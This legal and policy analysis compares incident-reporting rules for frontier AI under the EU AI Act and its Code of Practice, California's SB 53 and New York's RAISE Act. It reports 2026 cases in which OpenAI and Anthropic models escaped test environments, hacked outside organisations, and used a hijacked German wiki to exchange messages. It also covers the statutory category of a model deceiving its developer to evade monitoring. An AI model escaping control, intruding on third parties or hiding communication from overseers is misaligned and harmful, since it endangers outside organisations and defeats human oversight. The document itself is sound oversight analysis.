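# Incident reporting rules for frontier AI in the EU, California and New York compared

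## Who must report to whom under the three sets of rules

The European Union, California and New York each have rules requiring developers of frontier AI, the most capable AI models, to tell a public authority when something goes seriously wrong. The EU's rules are in the AI Act, its general AI law, and in a voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act. California's are in SB 53, a 2025 statute, and New York's are in the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Which government a developer must tell, and under which law, depends mostly on how much computing power went into the model and where the model is on sale or in use. The developer's revenue matters less than people tend to assume.

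In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when they broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and also told the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises the most capable models. In their view, EU law required a report of this incident but may not require a report of the next one. By October, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and it was unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while still in testing.

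### The EU's binding duty and its voluntary code

The EU's binding rule is a single clause, Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act. It requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models) to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Providers must report to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to the competent authorities of the member states. The clause doesn't set a number of days, prescribe a form, or explain when providers should also report to a national authority.

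The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail on reporting. Commitment 9 of its Safety and Security chapter covers serious incidents, and a provider can show that it complies with Article 55 by following it. Providers must report serious incidents even if they choose not to follow the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have both confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. In November 2025 the Commission added a reporting template, which follows the information that the Code asks for, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). These arrangements are in principle temporary, because Article 55 lets providers rely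 on a code only until a harmonised European standard appears.

Most of the best-known developers have signed the Code. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers incident reporting. Meta is not on the list, and Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that the company had announced in advance that it would not sign. Some of the smaller signatories may not have committed to incident reporting, because a company that neither has nor plans a systemic-risk model can sign the Code without that chapter.

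A provider that does not adhere to the Code still has a duty to report and must, in the words of the European Commission's *General FAQ*, "demonstrate compliance through other means". So if Meta has a model with systemic risk on the European market, it must report serious incidents to the AI Office just as OpenAI must. But Meta would have no agreed interpretation of "without undue delay" and the other loose terms in Article 55, and would have to defend its own.

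The rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but for a year the Commission could do little about a provider that didn't report incidents, because it could not yet request information, demand access to models or recall them (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The AI Office began enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026) and made its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Since it had to ask, the Commission presumably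 doesn't think the companies' own disclosures gave it a complete account.

The EU also amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, so older copies of the Act are out of date. The Omnibus rewrites the definition of a "safety component" and adds definitions of smaller companies, but it does not change the definition of a serious incident. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the law firm Orrick's list of the eight most important changes, does not mention Article 55 either, so the duty on providers of the most capable models seems unchanged. The Omnibus did change the AI Office's workload, and that change involves a second reporting duty with almost the same name.

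### The other "serious incident" duty in the AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act, which people often confuse with Article 55, also requires reports of serious incidents. It covers high-risk AI *systems*, which are finished products that the Act regulates because of their purpose, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 covers general-purpose *models*, whatever anyone builds on them. Under Article 73, the provider of the system reports to national authorities, as the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation notice sets out. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on that duty in September 2025, but the draft does not cover Article 55(1)(c), so developers cannot rely on it for the definitions or deadlines that apply to model incidents.

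Article 55 is already in force, but Article 73 has little practical effect until the obligations for high-risk systems apply. According to Orrick, the Omnibus postponed those obligations to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 where the system falls under existing EU product law.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including responsibility for receiving serious incident reports about them. If a company trains a systemic-risk model and sells a high-risk hiring tool that runs on it, a single failure could require two reports to the AI Office, under two different articles, once the high-risk rules apply.

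### How California and New York arrived at nearly the same law

Under California's SB 53, developers send their reports to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, the bill dates from 7 January 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it into law on 29 September. Amendments of 5 September gave the bill its final form and created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the statute's formal name. It has been in force since January 2026.

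New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and after lobbying from the technology industry, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling it back. She signed the original bill in return for a promise that lawmakers would make her changes the following year (Ha, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, 2025). She signed it on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). In her signing memorandum, she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

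Hochul signed the promised changes, in the form of a chapter amendment, on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeals the whole article that the original bill had added to the General Business Law and replaces it with a new one, largely on California's model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that both laws define catastrophic risk the same way and set identical requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports. The new article also replaces New York's original definition of a reportable incident and changes who receives the reports. According to Mondaq, the first version sent them to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division, while the new one sends them to an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. A good deal of online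 commentary from the winter of 2025–26 describes the repealed text.

The new office is now named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT). On 10 November 2026 it opened a portal where large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must register by 1 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Registration is separate from incident reporting. Under the Act, the company files a statement with its trading names, addresses, main owners and three contact people, so the office should already know whom to call when an accident happens. The company must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Without a current statement, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement.

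A third state, Illinois, has since passed a law that follows the same pattern. SB 315 was signed in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027, as does New York's law.

### Which models and which places the laws cover

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Training computation | More than 10^25 operations, as a presumption | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
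| Models below that line | The Commission can designate them | Outside the law | Outside the law |
| Link to the territory | Provider places the model on the EU market | No express condition | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state |
| Who receives the report | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Cal OES | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
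| Duty applies from | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The European threshold is ten times lower. A model that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train, on sale in Paris, San Francisco and New York, can produce a reportable incident only in Paris. And the EU's line is a presumption, so the Commission can also designate a model below it. A model may carry systemic risk, in the European Commission's explanation, either because it is very capable or because it has a significant impact on the internal market for other reasons. Neither state gave its regulator that power. If developers learn to get dangerous abilities out of less computation, Brussels can follow them down, while Sacramento and Albany would have to amend their statutes. (New York's office must recommend updates to the Act, if it has any, in yearly reports from 2028.)

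All three laws depend on how much computation was used to train a model, which the developer is best placed to know. New York counts the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold after its first release. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups complain that the AI Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation. The complaint applies at least as well to California and New York, where computation is the only test.

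The laws also differ in geographic reach. The AI Act applies to providers anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, as Cooley points out, and this market condition is the source of the doubt about escaped test models. The state laws apply earlier, because a company becomes a frontier developer once it begins training a large enough model, whether or not it ever releases the model. New York's Act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Under that wording, a model that exists only on a laboratory's servers in California might fall outside the Act, though a single team using it from a Manhattan office would probably be enough to bring it within the Act. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer has no such condition and depends only on computation, so the law's outer limit is left to general principles about how far one state may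 regulate conduct in another.

New York also exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI, along with Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium.

### The $500 million test does not decide who reports

Both state laws have two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A *large* frontier developer is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Developers in both tiers must report "critical safety incidents", the term both states use for reportable events. Some accounts of SB 53 mention only the large ones. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) described the bill that way when it passed, and so did the California Legislature's *SB 53* floor analysis. The bill's official subject line, "Artificial intelligence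 models: large developers", probably added to the confusion.

The New York and California statutes both apply incident reporting to all frontier developers, not only large ones. New York's Act says "a frontier developer shall report any critical safety incident", with no mention of size. It limits other duties to large frontier developers, who must publish a safety framework, send the office regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of models, and register. California's text makes the same division. Under the codified section that Counsel Stack reproduces, Cal OES must set up one mechanism for incident reports from "a frontier developer or a member of the public" and a separate confidential one for risk summaries from large frontier developers. The law firm ZwillGen reads SB 53 as covering all frontier developers, and Davis Polk reads the New York Act the same way.

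The difference matters most to a young company with a lot of capital and few customers. Suppose it finishes a training run above 10^26 operations in 2026, and its revenue grows from $300 million in 2025 to $900 million in 2026. Under the revenue test, it becomes a large frontier developer only in 2027, but it would already have to report an incident in the autumn of 2026 to Cal OES. A small laboratory owned by a technology giant has no such delay, because its parent's revenue counts as its own. The civil penalty clauses in both states name only large frontier developers, so a smaller company must report incidents but doesn't face those penalties if it fails to.

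Developers must sometimes report to other authorities besides the designated office. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, New York also requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction, within a shorter deadline. California has a similar rule for emergencies. The EU's Article 55 has no separate emergency channel, and providers report to the AI Office and whichever national authorities they judge appropriate.

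## What counts as a reportable incident

In the EU, an incident is reportable if the harm is serious enough. A single death can be enough, and so can serious damage to property. In California and New York, an incident is reportable only if it fits one of four scenarios, which excludes a death caused by a chatbot's bad advice.

### The EU's list of harms

The EU's definition is in Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which the European Commission quotes in its draft guidance on high-risk systems. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes, as the law firm Freshfields counts them:

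- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU thresholds are uneven. A disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, but an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations need not be serious, so in theory one discriminatory decision could qualify. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the assessment of property harm under the Commission's draft guidance depends partly on how permanent the damage is and how important the property is. For environmental harm, the guidance refers to existing directives, which presume long-lasting or irreversible damage to ecosystems. The guidance doesn't apply to incidents with general-purpose models, but their providers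 have little else that explains the same terms.

The Code of Practice repeats these harms, specifies that harm to health may be mental as well as physical, and adds "a serious cybersecurity breach". In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that category includes cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights (the numbers set in training that determine a model's outputs, so that copying them copies the model). The Code's definition of exfiltration also covers an intruder gaining access to the weights without copying them, and a model copying itself out of storage.

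Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity breaches. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails for any term that Article 3 defines, including "serious incident". If a thief copies a model's weights and does nothing with them, that is a breach of the kind the Code lists, but it may not be a serious incident. It also isn't obvious that an AI *system* has malfunctioned, since the weights were only stored on a disk.

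The problem does not arise for many real breaches, because they lead to something on the Act's list. An attack that exposes personal data probably infringes data protection law, and one that wrecks a company's servers may do serious harm to property. For a theft of model weights with no further consequences, the category seems to depend on what the Code's signatories have promised. They accept in the Code's recitals that its commitments should serve to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and a company that has promised to report weight theft would have trouble arguing that the promise requires nothing. Meta, which has not signed, could argue that Article 55 does not require it to report such a theft.

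### How strong the causal link must be

The words "directly or indirectly" cover harm caused through someone else's decision. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that the Commission considers an indirect link sufficient and gives the example of a doctor who harms a patient by relying on an AI system's incorrect medical analysis.

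Signatories must also report before they are certain, because the duty applies if they "establish or suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model caused the harm. Taylor Wessing describes a similar threshold for high-risk systems. If a man dies after mixing two medicines that a chatbot wrongly described as safe together, the provider may never be able to prove why he took them, but the duty can apply without that proof. A bare accusation isn't enough to trigger it, though the Code doesn't explain how much more is needed. Signatories can't avoid the duty by not looking, because they undertake to check police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make early reporting a little easier for a company's lawyers to accept.

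In California and New York, the theft of model weights counts as an incident only if it *results in* death or injury, and loss of control only if it *causes* death or injury. Neither state's definition mentions suspicion or indirect causes. For catastrophic risks, the test is whether the model would "materially contribute" to the harm. Both states disregard harm that a model does in combination with other software unless the model's own contribution was material.

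### The four scenarios in California and New York

New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 gives California's list in almost the same words:

- Somebody accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
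- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception does not count.

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. If a gang used a frontier model to plan a conventional bombing that killed 60 people, the attack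 would probably not qualify.

It is less clear whether the harm must reach these figures before a developer has to report it. Suppose a model's autonomous cyberattack could have caused $2 billion in damage but caused only $20 million. A lawyer could argue that a catastrophic risk had partly materialised. The more natural reading is that a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage materialises only when that much harm occurs. California also excludes lost equity value from property damage, but New York's list of definitions does not include this exception.

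The deception scenario is the only one that requires no harm. Its exception for evaluations makes sense, because laboratories tempt models to cheat so that they can study the result, but the boundary will be hard to draw. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a test in which a researcher dared an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from its closed environment and get in touch. The model succeeded, and then built a route to the wider internet. A test can therefore elicit behaviour beyond what it was meant to elicit, and the exception does not cover that additional behaviour.

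### Five cases under each definition

| Case | AI Act, Article 3(49) | Code of Practice | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights; no injuries | Doubtful | Yes, as a cybersecurity breach | No |
| One person dies after following a chatbot's advice | Yes, even if the link is indirect | Yes, on reasonable suspicion | No |
| A model causes a power cut; no injuries, under $1 billion in damage | Yes, if serious and irreversible | Same, or as a cyberattack | No |
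| A deployed model deceives its developer; no harm | No | No, unless it amounts to a serious security breach | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Loss of control causes a minor injury | No | No | Yes |

Neither the EU definition nor the states' covers everything the other does. The EU's covers more kinds of harm, and at a much smaller scale than the $1 billion or 50 casualties in the states' catastrophic-risk test. But the states require developers to report dangerous deception even if no harm has occurred, and their "bodily injury" does not have to be serious. A developer therefore can't rely on the EU definition to identify every incident it must report in California and New York.

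The power cut is less clear than the table suggests, because electricity usually comes back and a blackout that ends the same evening is hard to call irreversible. The provider might instead have to ask whether the blackout did serious harm to property. The minor injury is also unclear, because New York's list of definitions doesn't explain what "loss of control" means. Suppose a model running a warehouse robot ignores a stop command and the robot bruises a worker's arm. On a literal reading, the developer must report the bruise to Cal OES but doesn't have to report the death of the man who mixed his medicines.

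The definitions overlap for the largest disasters. If a model's autonomous cyberattack killed 60 people, the developer would have to report it under all three laws, assuming the laws covered both the model and the developer.

### Near misses and New York's original definition

The Code's glossary defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories don't have to report a near miss by itself. If a serious incident happens, they must report any patterns in their monitoring that they can reasonably connect with it, including data on near misses. The AI Office may therefore learn of a series of near misses only after a serious incident has followed them. According to one of the Code's recitals, the reason for keeping records in advance is that the evidence "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company notices an incident.

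The state laws have no general category for near misses, although the deception scenario covers a narrow set of them. California's bill was originally broader, but according to the legislature's analysis, lawmakers responded to opponents by limiting certain categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm".

New York's first approach was different again. The New York State Senate's print S6953-A, an early version of the RAISE bill, used the term "safety incident" and asked whether an event provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled through a weapon of mass destruction or certain criminal conduct by a model. The kinds of event that could supply the evidence were:

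- a model acting autonomously in ways that no user had requested
- theft, escape, inadvertent release or malicious use of the weights, or unauthorised access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of the model

Under this wording, a developer would probably have had to report the theft of its weights even if no one had yet used them to cause injury. It would probably also have had to report a model that escaped a test environment and attacked another company, if the escape showed that a much worse attack had become more likely. But developers would have had to judge what "increased risk" meant, and unauthorised use could be as ordinary as someone logging in with a stolen password. Governor Hochul's complaint that the obligations were not specific enough therefore had some basis, although the requirement for demonstrable evidence would have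 filtered out most trivial events.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026

OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face began with a test of how well its models could hack. The company had switched off the models' usual safety filters for the test, and the models were apparently looking for the answers to it. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's later technical account, reports that OpenAI's agents had also reached other third parties' environments. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

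This was a cyberattack, so under the Code it was reportable if the breach was serious, as it seems to have been. Under Article 3(49) alone, whether it was reportable depends more on the damage, and KQED reported at the time that it was still unclear whether the attackers had taken customer or partner data. This dependence on damage may be why Bastians and Herbosch consider the incident reportable but doubt that the next one will be.

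At least one of the models was unreleased, so the doubt about models still in testing applies here too. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that a model may fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it. A signatory such as OpenAI has weaker grounds to object, because the Code's incident commitment covers "the entire model lifecycle", including development before a model reaches the market.

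OpenAI reported this attack to the AI Office, and Foo (2026) quotes Commission officials who said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents before the public knew. But in September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Independent researchers had alleged that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used it for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation.

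News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it, and inferred that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission's confirmation that it had. The Commission's spokesperson would not give the date of the report, so even if OpenAI filed one, outsiders cannot tell whether it arrived "without undue delay".

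It is not publicly known whether California received a report. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. KQED does not name those authorities, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law. New York's Act was not yet in force.

KQED concludes that SB 53 did not require a report, partly because the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But that exclusion applies only to the deception scenario, and only if the evaluation was designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking. The other three scenarios do not apply because the attack caused no known injury and nothing close to $1 billion in known damage. There is at least an argument for reporting under the deception scenario, because the models got past OpenAI's controls and an autonomous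 cyberattack is on the list of catastrophic behaviours. But exploiting a software flaw is not obviously a "deceptive technique" against the developer, so OpenAI could defend a decision not to report.

At the end of July, Anthropic announced that its models had hacked into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Foo reports that the Commission had a private briefing, which is not necessarily a formal incident report. These break-ins raise the same issues under the Code as OpenAI's. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, adds that the AI Office sent its requests for information after judging that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient.

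Milder misbehaviour would probably fall below every threshold. For example, a model might work around a restriction on a live government website during an evaluation and submit a false form, without causing injury or serious damage. Working around the restriction would be at most a minor security breach under the Code. The state laws cover deception of the developer, and here the model deceives the agency.

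### Whether the state trigger comes too late

The main criticism of the state definitions is that they usually require a report only after someone has been killed or injured. KQED points out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how often models have escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it. Fischer and Presta (2026) similarly object in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report. The criticism is strongest for stolen weights, because a warning would be most useful before the thief has used the model to injure someone.

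OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but asked California to extend it in August 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for events such as break-ins. This would not lower the reporting threshold, but companies would presumably find more incidents. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, objects that the extra staff and technology would burden smaller developers most and could protect OpenAI from competition, though he accepts that the safeguards may be necessary.

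The argument for a narrow trigger is that it keeps reports few enough to be usable. Models under development often do things their developers did not intend, and an emergency agency that received reports of them all would struggle to find the few that mattered. An injury is also easier to identify than an increase in risk. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong and that he had worked to produce a bill the governor would sign.

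Europe's trigger is wider, but there is little sign so far that it has produced many reports. One or two formal reports from OpenAI have become public, depending on which account of the German wiki is right. Companies may be under-reporting, and a regulator that enforced the rule strictly might receive many more. But the attack on Hugging Face was the most serious of OpenAI's known incidents, and California's law gave the company no clear duty to report it. A trigger that does not clearly cover an incident that serious seems too narrow, even if the state has good reason not to want a report of every failed test.

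## Deadlines, report contents and what follows a report

When an incident must be reported in all three places, New York usually has the earliest deadline and California the latest. The EU's deadline depends on the kind of harm, and its reports require far more detail than either state's. The deadlines also run from different moments, which can matter more than the number of days.

### The ordinary deadlines

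Measure 9.3 of the Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, gives signatories these deadlines for an initial report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations

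Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident. A signatory may miss a deadline only in "exceptional circumstances", which the Code doesn't define. A provider that has not signed, such as Meta, has no fixed number of days in which to report.

A report on a power failure that kills nobody can therefore be due eight days before a report on a death, presumably because infrastructure failures and cyberattacks can spread while the authorities wait. The 10-day deadline for reporting a death can also pass before the death occurs, for example if a model injures someone who dies 12 days later and the company knew of the model's role from the start. The company would then probably have to rely on the exception.

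In California, a frontier developer must ordinarily report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it, under the statutory text that Counsel Stack reproduces. An analysis by the California State Assembly differs from the statute in describing the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the period runs from the developer's determination that an incident has occurred, or from its "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The section doesn't specify which starting point applies if both occur. It is presumably the earlier one, since the reasonable-belief wording would have no effect if developers could choose the later one.

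### Why the starting point matters

Suppose a company's engineers have the essential facts on 1 March, but its lawyers don't conclude until 20 March that the event was a critical safety incident. In New York the report would be due on 4 March. In California the company could argue that it "discovered" the incident only when the lawyers finished, so the report would be due on 4 April. That is 31 days after the New York deadline, although the two states' reporting periods differ by only 12 days. A California court might well reject the argument, but the reporting section doesn't define discovery.

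The EU's reporting period can also start late. Hugging Face detected the July 2026 intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own evaluation. On a natural reading of the Code, OpenAI's five days began only when it made that connection. Signatories must report suspected causal links as well as proven ones, but the period doesn't begin until they know their model was involved.

None of the three reporting provisions specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's. OpenAI's on-call staff saw a warning on 27 June and let the evaluation continue. If the reporting period starts when an engineer on a night shift learns of a problem, a company may miss the deadline before its management hears of it. But counting only management's knowledge gives a company a reason to pass bad news upwards slowly.

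### The 24-hour rule in California and New York

Both states set a shorter deadline for emergencies. Once a developer finds that an incident has put someone in imminent danger of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority. The 24 hours start when the developer discovers the danger, which may be days after it discovers the incident.

The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. If a thief has copied a model's weights and is about to use them in an attack, but nobody has been hurt yet, the rule would not require the developer to call the police.

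It is less clear whether the emergency disclosure replaces the ordinary report. CalMatters, a California news outlet, describes a single report to the state, due within 15 days or, in an emergency, 24 hours. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, likewise describes the period as shortened to 24 hours. There is some support in the statutes for treating the emergency disclosure as a replacement, because both make the ordinary duty "subject to" the emergency rule.

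The better reading is that the developer must perform both duties, since they have different recipients and doing both is easy. If a call to the police replaced the report, the most dangerous incidents could be missing from the annual statistics, which cover only incidents that the designated office has reviewed. In California, one prompt filing might satisfy both duties, since Cal OES is arguably a public safety agency. New York's office belongs to a financial regulator, so a developer there should expect to contact two bodies.

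### How New York kept its 72 hours

Governor Hochul's first proposed rewrite of the RAISE Act was almost a copy of SB 53. It allowed 15 days for reporting and required a report only when an incident had definitely taken place, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief test but gave up a ban on releasing unsafe models. CSIS notes that SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, also used 72 hours, as do some rules on data breaches and on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure.

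The case for fast reporting is that a model that has hurt one person may still be running in thousands of other places. Companies can also fail to act on internal warnings. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing in August 2026 that OpenAI had detected similar behaviour from its agents in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack but had not fixed the problem in time (CalMatters, hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). An outside authority that was notified early could at least ask why the model was still running.

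The case for more time is that early accounts are often wrong, and that the people who would write the report are also trying to contain the damage. Investigations can also be slow. An Anthropic manager told the same hearing that the company had reviewed 141,000 test logs to find three break-ins by its own models.

That search would not have used up any of New York's 72 hours, because the period starts only when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Three days seems enough to write the report, which can be a few sentences long and amended later. Developers would have a much stronger case for more time if they had to explain *why* the model failed by a deadline, but New York doesn't set one for that.

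### One death under three sets of rules

Suppose a frontier model that controls factory machinery stops following its operators' commands, and a worker dies. The developer has signed the Code, and all three laws cover the model. The developer learns of the incident and any continuing danger at 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027.

| | Danger has passed | Danger continues |
|---|---|---|
| New York | New York office by 09:00 on 4 March | Appropriate authority by 09:00 on 2 March; New York office by 09:00 on 4 March |
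| EU | AI Office by 11 March | AI Office by 11 March |
| California | Cal OES by 16 March | Appropriate authority by 09:00 on 2 March; Cal OES by 16 March |

If the emergency disclosure replaced the ordinary report, the 4 March and 16 March dates in the right-hand column would no longer apply. The EU date is an outer limit, so a signatory that knew the machine was still dangerous and waited until 11 March would have trouble showing that it had reported "without undue delay".

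CSIS writes that developers have longer to report in the EU than under most US bills. This is true for emergencies, where the EU has no equivalent of the 24-hour rule, but CSIS's own list of deadlines contradicts it for ordinary reports. Of the six state bills it compares, California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and Massachusetts's S. 2630 allow 15 days, the same as the longest EU deadline. The EU deadline for a death is 10 days. Michigan's bill lets the developer decide whether to report. Only the RAISE Act and the defunct SB 1047 set a 72-hour deadline, which is still longer than the two days the EU allows for critical infrastructure.

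### What the report must contain

The EU's initial report has seven items:

- when the incident began and ended
- the harm, and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the available material on the model's role
- what the company has done or intends to do in response
- what the company recommends that the authorities do

The final report adds a root cause analysis, which covers the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. It also includes any related pattern in the company's monitoring data. Signatories give this information to the best of their knowledge and record what they don't yet know, so missing evidence is no reason to delay the initial report.

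Incident reports in California and New York have the same four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether the event involved internal use of a frontier model. For the factory death, a developer could write that on 1 March its model stopped obeying its operators and a worker died, that this was a loss of control causing death, and that the model was not in internal use. That would arguably be a complete report, even without the model's name or an explanation of what the company has done to prevent a second death.

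The rules differ more after the first report. Until an incident is resolved, a signatory must update the AI Office at least every four weeks. In the factory example, if the company filed the initial report on 11 March, the first update would be due by 8 April. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution, so if the company resolved the incident on 1 May, the report would be due by 30 June. An incident counts as resolved once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The company initially decides whether it has met this test, and there is no limit on how long it may take.

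In California and New York, a developer that learns more after reporting an incident "may" file an amended report, but neither state's reporting section requires one, even if the first report turns out to be wrong. New York therefore gets early notice of an incident but might never learn its cause, whereas the EU's AI Office waits longer but should eventually receive an explanation. A rule that combined New York's first deadline with the EU's final report would be better than either.

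Signatories must also keep their documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. The states' reporting sections set no retention period. Digital Policy Alert describes the Commission's November 2025 reporting template as a way to show compliance with Article 55 itself, so a provider that hasn't signed the Code could presumably use it too.

### Who sees the reports

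Very little of this information reaches the public. Signatories' reports fall under Article 78, the AI Act's confidentiality rule. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so the public cannot obtain them through records requests. Even the copies sent to California's legislators may have trade secrets redacted, according to CalMatters.

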